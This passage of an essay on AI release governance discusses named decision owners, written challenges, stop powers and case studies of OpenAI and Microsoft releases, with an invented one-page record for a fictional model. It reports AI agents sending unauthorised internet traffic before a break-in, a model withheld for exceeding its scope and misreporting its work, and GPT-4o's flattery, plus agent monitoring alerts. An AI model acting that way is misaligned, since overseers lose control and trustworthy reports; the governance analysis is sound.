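Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long its agreed independent review took. They worry that companies will start on the next model with unresolved questions about the last one, though they do not claim that review has to take less time than development. In OpenAI's case, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A reviewer's right to refuse is of little use if she learns about a problem like this two months after agreeing.

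For now, they ask companies only to publish who holds each power, record their decisions and report the two times. The power to stop would come later, by contract and eventually by law.

### Where the proposal is weak

Rosenbacke and colleagues openly acknowledge several problems. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw or move the work to another country. A stop that bound only the first company to sign would put that company at a disadvantage, so they suggest that the stop take effect only when a set number of companies have signed. A supervisor would still depend on the company for access and expertise, and many of the people able to do the job have worked for an AI company or will. A published record could reveal a weakness to attackers. Somebody also has to watch the supervisor, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that whoever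 does so would need watching too.

They also know that people with the power to stop may never use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They therefore want a company to show that someone has used its power to stop or tested it under independent observation, or else to admit that neither has happened. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

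The main weakness is the lack of evidence that any of this would work. The paper describes the fifty old mechanisms as illustrations. The list includes some that failed, but the paper doesn't compare organisations that had a named decision owner with similar ones that did not. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

They also understate the drawbacks. They write of surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges who sign for their decisions that "none of them is slower for it". This may be true of a signature, which blocks nothing, but it is unlikely to be true of a supervisor with the power to block dangerous models, who will sometimes block a safe one. With the error rates used earlier, adding an independent supervisor to a careful internal reviewer nearly doubles the share of safe models that the company holds back, from 10% to 19%. For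 a public release, the added protection could justify that increase.

The supervisor, like an assessor with a veto, could end up weighing benefits even if money from a common pool protected her from the company's displeasure. A published list of conditions for a stop would help, because she would then mostly judge whether the company had met those conditions.

I'd adopt the named owner and the prior written challenge immediately, because they take few resources and a company can do both alone. The supervisor's role needs a trial first, perhaps with power over one item on the list.

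### What law and agreements require

The EU's voluntary code of practice lets a company separate ownership of a risk from its assessment, much as the SaferAI scheme does. But a company could assign an owner to every risk and still have no one sign off on a release.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a wave of US state laws that require transparency plans, critical incident reports and, in Illinois, safety audits. New California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Disclosure and audit requirements make it easier to find out what a company did, but a company could presumably meet them without naming the person who accepted a risk.

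The White House accord of September 2026 assigns responsibilities more explicitly, although it is voluntary and only a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main terms. Each company promises to have internal controls on its models and to "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work. An outside auditor also assesses whether they work. An independent board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

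None of these four layers includes a decision about release. The teams and auditors check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which they can be even on a model that the company should not have released. The committee comes closest to having the power to stop a release, since ensuring that the company fixes a problem might mean holding the launch until it does, but the quoted terms do not settle whether the committee can do this. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

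The White House announced on December 3, 2026 that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance with the accord.

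The Tallis committee already reviewed compliance, so Tallis could sign the accord now and would need to add only an outside auditor and a more independent committee. Signing would still leave it unclear who had accepted the risk, because the reporter who asked would get five accurate answers instead of four.

The accord's signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The kind of contract Rosenbacke and colleagues want, in which several companies agree on when someone may stop them, would probably need legal review for the same reason.

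### A one-page record for Tallis 4

The SaferAI framework suggests that companies keep a register showing each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the indicators that track it and an action plan. These fields leave out benefits and dissent, both of which a release decision needs.

The record below applies the limits that Tallis might have fixed before testing. The details are as invented as the company.

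| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Sell Tallis 4 to 12 vetted hospitals from June 3. No public release. Use by Tallis staff has its own record. |
| Estimate | 4% chance that the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. Range 1% to 12%, low confidence. |
| Dissent | Seven of nine assessors accept 4%. Two say 10%, because the volunteers had only two days. |
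| Challenge | May 20: a reviewer on the board's staff asked for another month of tests before any release. Accepted for the public, overridden for the hospitals. |
| Claimed benefits | Faster drug research, according to the hospital group, which wants the model. Sales of $6 million a month, according to Tallis's finance staff. A public release would add $34 million a month. Nobody independent has checked these figures. |
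| Residual risk accepted | The 4% chance, with safeguards that survived only two days of attacks after the last fix. The top of the range is above the 10% limit. |
| Reasons | "We can cut off 12 customers in an afternoon. I would not accept this risk for the public, whom we can't vet." |
| Accuracy | The head of assessment confirms that this page reports her team's findings correctly. |
| Signature | Joan Pettifer, chief executive, May 27. Copy to the board committee the same day. The committee can halt the sale at any time. |
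| Reversal | The head of security ends access, without asking the chief executive, if anyone gets past the filter or a new estimate exceeds 10%. Engineers tested the cut-off on May 25. Permission expires on September 1 unless she signs again. |

Pettifer has to give reasons in her own words even if all her advisers agree with her. She could still sign without thinking, but a sentence about cutting off 12 customers gives a director something to question, which "I followed the process" would not. The entry on benefits shows that one estimate came from a customer and that she gave up $34 million a month, so nobody can later say that the company ignored the risk to make money.

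Because of the expiry date, she has to look again when the volunteers' two days are no longer the best evidence. The reversal entry covers problems like the one four months after the original launch, when a user published a way past the filter. Nobody at Tallis had decided in advance what to do about that, or who would do it.

The dates in the record matter as much as the names. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can log a genuine objection after the decision. Such an entry shows that somebody heard the objection, but not that it could have changed the decision. In this record, the objection came a week before the signature and stopped the public release.

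## Judging a company's arrangement by its release decisions

A director could read the one-page record for Tallis 4 and see who accepted the risk and why. Outsiders rarely get such a record for a real model. They have to piece each decision together from company announcements, court testimony and the recollections of former employees. Asking the same five questions every time makes the gaps easier to see:

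1. What did the assessors find?
2. What did they recommend?
3. Who decided?
4. Which benefits did the decision-maker weigh?
5. Did a named person answer for the result?

The cases below all involve OpenAI, and one also involves Microsoft. Outsiders know more about OpenAI than about its competitors because it has been through a long lawsuit, several former employees have spoken out, and it has published accounts of its own incidents. The cases therefore do not show that OpenAI makes worse decisions than its competitors.

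### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review the most capable models before their first release. Microsoft said in a 2023 statement that reaching certain capability thresholds would trigger a review, and that the companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told *The New York Times* that he had heard the test used GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval (Roose, 2024). According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering it more widely.

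Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied this, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI model. A syndicated copy of the article in the NZ Herald still includes the denial. After publication, Shaw said that "after more research" Microsoft had found a "small flight" (a limited trial on real users) that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. He also said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

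Shaw's correction confirms which model Microsoft used and that nobody on the board had reviewed the test in advance. Kokotajlo is the main source for the wider launch, and the correction does not settle whether the board should have stopped it.

No assessor is known to have made any findings or recommendations before the test began, so users discovered the strange behaviour themselves. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test or what it might have learned from it. Roose's article does not identify the manager who started the test or any benefits he or she weighed. The denial suggests that Microsoft had no record its spokesman could easily look up, although he may just have asked the wrong people.

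In Microsoft's defence, the trial was small, which is a sensible way to learn how a model behaves. Microsoft could also have argued that a small trial is not a release, though the board's later approval would then have been unnecessary. A company that requires review before release therefore has to define the smallest trial that counts as a release. Tallis would have needed such a definition to decide whether its engineers' six weeks of using an untested model counted.

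The later approval is weak evidence that the test was acceptable. By then the board knew that nothing terrible had happened, and refusing would not have undone the test. The 2023 statement could also have misled a careful reader. Microsoft and OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4, but a reader would naturally have assumed that they did so before any member of the public used it. Anyone who hears that a company reviewed a model should ask when the review took place and when the first outsider used the model.

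OpenAI's directors apparently did not know about the test. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, Altman failed to tell them. The excerpt also describes Altman telling the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

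Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman once wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

Both accounts come from a bitter dispute over Altman's leadership, and outsiders can't check them. If they are accurate, senior people at OpenAI were relying on Altman's word about what the safety board or the lawyers had decided. Toner could have answered her question in minutes if the safety board had sent a dated approval straight to the directors, and Murati could have answered hers with a written clearance from the lawyers.

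### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to a restricted release

The assessors' finding on GPT-6 Astra is much easier to trace. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, states that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The evidence came from several days of internal tests and from expert assessments.

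OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work. In September it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and it released the model with restricted cyber functions.

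The public therefore knows, at least in outline, what the assessors found, but not what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Both August posts list "OpenAI" as the author and use "we" or "ours" when discussing the decisions. Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, but the posts don't identify which of them did.

OpenAI did describe the benefits it hoped for. In the August 7 post, it argued that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. At the launch, Altman predicted "a boom of entrepreneurship, of creativity, of economic growth, of scientific discovery", as Israel National News reported. Neither statement quantifies those benefits or compares them with the residual risk. By contrast, the August 18 post quantifies the burden of one safeguard, stating that monitoring the models takes roughly 20% of the computing power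 used to run them.

The restrictions on Astra's cyber functions are the best public sign that somebody weighed the benefits against the risk separately for different uses. A company that only asked whether Astra was safe would have had to release all of it or none. Tallis made a similar distinction when it sold its model to 12 hospitals and kept it from the public. But outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI chose its restrictions, or whether its advisers wanted stricter ones.

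It is also hard to know how much of the slowdown was due to the assessment. OpenAI attributed it to both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in came first, and the company had responded immediately by pausing some of its research. A pause that followed a warning with no recent incident would be better evidence that assessors can stop work. The August 7 restrictions come closest, because they followed a finding about Astra within a day and Astra had played no part in the break-in. The recent break-in may still have made the company more cautious.

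### GPT-6.1 Astra and an assessor who discussed usefulness

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users.

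Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when it runs into difficulties. A model that gives up at the first obstacle will seldom exceed its authority, but it will also finish little of what people ask. Jain noted that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

Here an assessor is discussing usefulness, which assessors should not weigh under the argument for dividing the work. But an assessor can describe a trade-off without choosing a point on it. Suppose one version of a model finishes 900 of 1,000 difficult tasks and exceeds its authority in 20 of them, while a more cautious version finishes 800 and exceeds its authority in 5. An assessor can report all four numbers without judging whether the extra work is worth the extra breaches. Whoever picks the cautious version gives up 100 finished tasks to avoid 15 breaches, and has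 therefore judged a breach to be at least 6.7 times as bad as an unfinished task.

It is unclear who made this second kind of judgment at OpenAI. If leadership had set the bar before the tests, Jain's team only had to measure the model against it. If the safety team set the bar itself, or decided afterwards how much laziness to tolerate, it made part of the risk-benefit decision. The bar does not obviously come from the Preparedness Framework, whose thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. The board's committee can halt a release for reasons outside those thresholds, but Jain's published statements do not show whether it was involved.

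The decision seems to have hurt OpenAI, since it became public one day before the company's annual developer conference. But Israel National News reported that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before and planned to release more soon. It is much easier for a company to hold back one model when customers can buy several others. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, and the heads of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. Holding back the model that week is therefore limited evidence of what OpenAI would do at a quieter time.

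A company may also publish less evidence about a model it doesn't release. When it announced the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to publish its preparedness findings "with each frontier model release". That promise does not cover models it holds back, so outsiders could end up knowing more about the models that passed than about the ones that failed. The company's own staff may also still have access to a model that it withholds from customers.

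### Who owned the warning signs in May

Nobody at OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody had recognised it beforehand. The five questions therefore fit this case badly. But engineers had seen the warning signs in May, two months before an audit showed how much they mattered. During those two months, somebody should have been responsible for finding out what the signs meant and had the power to halt the tests. The public accounts do not identify anyone in that role.

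The signs may not have been obvious. Large computer systems constantly produce odd signals, and a company that stopped work for each one would get little done. Investigating them is much less disruptive. If engineers saw 200 odd signals a month and each took half a day to explain, that would be 100 days of work, or about five full-time people. Someone responsible for warning signs could investigate every one and ask for a pause only when no explanation was found.

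OpenAI has since given this job to several teams. Under the arrangement described in its August 18 post, a highest-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause the activity". This reverses the usual burden of proof, but with three teams alerted, each may assume that another will act. Putting a named person on duty would make it clear who has to respond.

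The early results are encouraging. According to Business Today, in September the system flagged a separate breach of the rules within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the system and found that it would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Neither result shows how well the system handles a sign that nobody has learned to recognise, which was the problem in May.

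Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every AI agent (a system that keeps acting on an instruction without further prompting) has a named owner. The owner would record the agent's purpose in one line and set a date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. An engineer who saw something odd would then at least know whom to call.

### Where the public record stops

The table compares the three cases in which a company put a model in front of outsiders or decided against doing so.

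| Question | India test, 2022 | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | No prior review | Critical level not ruled out, later confirmed | Did not stay reliably enough within its scope |
| Recommendation | None known | Not public | Not public |
| Decision-maker | Microsoft, no person named | "OpenAI" | "OpenAI" |
| Benefits weighed | Not public | Several claimed, no comparison published | Less laziness, no comparison published |
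| Named person who answered for it | None | None | Jain explained the decision, but may not have made it |

OpenAI told the public far more about its findings in 2026 than Microsoft did about its test in 2022. But the advisers' recommendations remain hidden, so outsiders can't tell whether an executive followed or overruled them. A company could publish the same findings whether it released a model against strong advice or with everyone's support.

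OpenAI may have a full, unpublished record of each decision, and its board's committee may have read it. But companies should be able to publish more without exposing secrets. Anthropic attributed its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and the research threshold to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a company could likewise say who made a release decision.

### Four signs that a reader can check

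A director, a regulator or an outside assessor can ask for more information than the public gets. These signs help show whether an arrangement affects decisions or only describes them.

| Sign | Evidence to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders give written reasons when they overrule a recommendation | The recommendation, the reply and the date of each | Advisers may recommend only what leaders want, which leaves nothing to overrule |
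| Decisions change after a challenge | The plan before the challenge and the plan after it | A company may count small changes of wording |
| Assessors finish before anyone fixes the launch date | Dates of the final version, the assessment and the first promise to a customer | Assessors can finish early by testing very little |
| Somebody has used the power to stop | What they stopped, for how long and what it cost | The stop may have been cheap, or have come only after harm |

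Advisers can be wrong, so an overruled recommendation is not in itself a bad sign. OpenAI warned Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly because reducing the model's inaccurate and strange responses might take time, but Microsoft went ahead, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Microsoft may have had good reasons. If it had written them down, someone could later have compared both sides' predictions with what happened.

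Over several launches, such a file becomes a track record. Suppose assessors object to ten launches because they expect users to get past the safeguards within three months. An executive overrules them every time, and users get past the safeguards that quickly in seven cases. The executive can still argue that the benefits were worth the risk, but can no longer call the assessors alarmists. If users succeed only once, the assessors should probably reconsider how they interpret their tests.

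A count of decisions changed after a challenge should appear with the total number of challenges. A company that changed 12 decisions after 15 challenges is very different from one that changed 12 after 300. A high share is not always better, because assessors may raise only the objections they expect to win. The count also omits early advice, such as when an assessor informally persuades an engineer to drop a risky feature before there is a plan to challenge.

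The easiest sign to check is probably whether a company set its launch date before its risk assessment began. OpenAI's 2024 launch of GPT-4o is an example. According to an OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal, the preparedness team realised that its testing time would be tight. A few weeks before the launch date, it began "dry runs" so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It also booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. This was good preparation, but it means that OpenAI had a launch date before the assessors had the model.

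The team had also agreed on a "fallback plan" with the company's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

A fallback reduces the cost of following the assessors' advice to withhold a model. If withholding a safe model would cost $40 million and releasing a dangerous one would cost $1 billion, the earlier formula gives a cut-off of 40/1,040, or 3.8%, above which the company should withhold the model. If launching an older version instead would preserve all but $4 million of the benefit, the cut-off falls to 4/1,004, or 0.4%. At an estimated risk of 2%, the same executive would release the new version if there were no fallback but withhold it if there were one. However, a fallback doesn't help if testers run out of time and miss the problem.

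When a company assesses a model's risks reveals more about its arrangement than how long the assessment takes. The Decoder mentions reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He could be right, since a computer can repeat in an hour some tests that used to take people a week. But faster tests don't justify promising a model to customers before anyone has read the results.

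### Why a count of stops misleads

Companies and regulators can't reliably measure safety by counting stopped launches, because the count depends on both how many dangerous models reach the reviewer and how good the reviewer is. Two very different companies can therefore have the same count.

Suppose two companies each make 50 release decisions. The first develops its models carefully, and only 2 of the 50 are dangerous. Its reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones, the rates used earlier for a careful reviewer. On average, she blocks 1.6 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones, or 6.4 in total. The second company is careless, and 20 of its models are dangerous. Its reviewer catches only 30% of dangerous models and blocks 1% of safe ones, which comes to 6.3 blocked models on average.

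| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models submitted | 2 | 20 |
| Models stopped | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Dangerous models released | 0.4 | 14 |

Both companies could report about six stops, even though the careless one releases 35 times as many dangerous models. Rosenbacke and colleagues likewise argue that frequent stops may mean either that a supervisor is vigilant or that the work reaching her is poor, so the reasons for each stop are more informative than the total.

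Setting a target number of blocked releases would make this worse. A reviewer who needed one more by December could block a harmless model. She could also wait until the release review to report a problem she had noticed in March, even if reporting it then might have let the engineers fix it and avoid the block.

A count of zero is also ambiguous, because the power may never have been needed or its holder may be too frightened to use it. A rehearsal can remove part of the doubt. Tallis's engineers tested the cut-off for its hospital customers before the sale, which showed that the switch worked but not that the head of security would use it against the chief executive's wishes. To learn whether she would, a board could ask her to describe a time she refused something important and what happened to her afterwards.

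### Why a few known cases cannot give a rate

Two of the three release cases above ended in some kind of restraint, but the cases are not a fair sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies show restraint. People hear about a decision because a company announced it, an employee left angry or a court demanded testimony.

Suppose assessors object to 100 decisions at one company, and executives answer 90 of the objections properly and ignore 10. Leaks and lawsuits expose 30% of the ignored objections, and the company publicises 3% of those answered, because most of them are dull. The public then hears about roughly three of each and might conclude that the company ignores half of all objections, when it ignores 10%. If the company instead publicised its good decisions often and its former employees kept quiet, the public would underestimate how often it ignores objections.

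Users can also notice some kinds of failure more easily than others. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman acknowledged GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", meaning too eager to flatter, after an update. Anybody chatting with the model could see that, whereas what the chief executive's memo left out was not visible to anyone outside Tallis.

Three good release decisions, even if chosen at random, cannot rule out that a company mishandles most of its decisions. If a company mishandled 60% of them, three chosen at random would all have been handled well 6.4% of the time (0.4³).

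A single case can prove that something is possible. The India test shows that a company can put a model in front of users without the review it had agreed to, and the pauses of August 2026 show that a company can interrupt valuable work. Estimating how often either happens requires a complete list of decisions, including routine ones. A company releases too few major models for this, so the list should include earlier choices, such as which tests to skip and which staff may use an unfinished model. An outside assessor could then pick ten entries at random and ask for the file on each. If a quarter of the decisions on a long list involved an ignored objection, and the files recorded those objections, the assessor would miss all of them only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).
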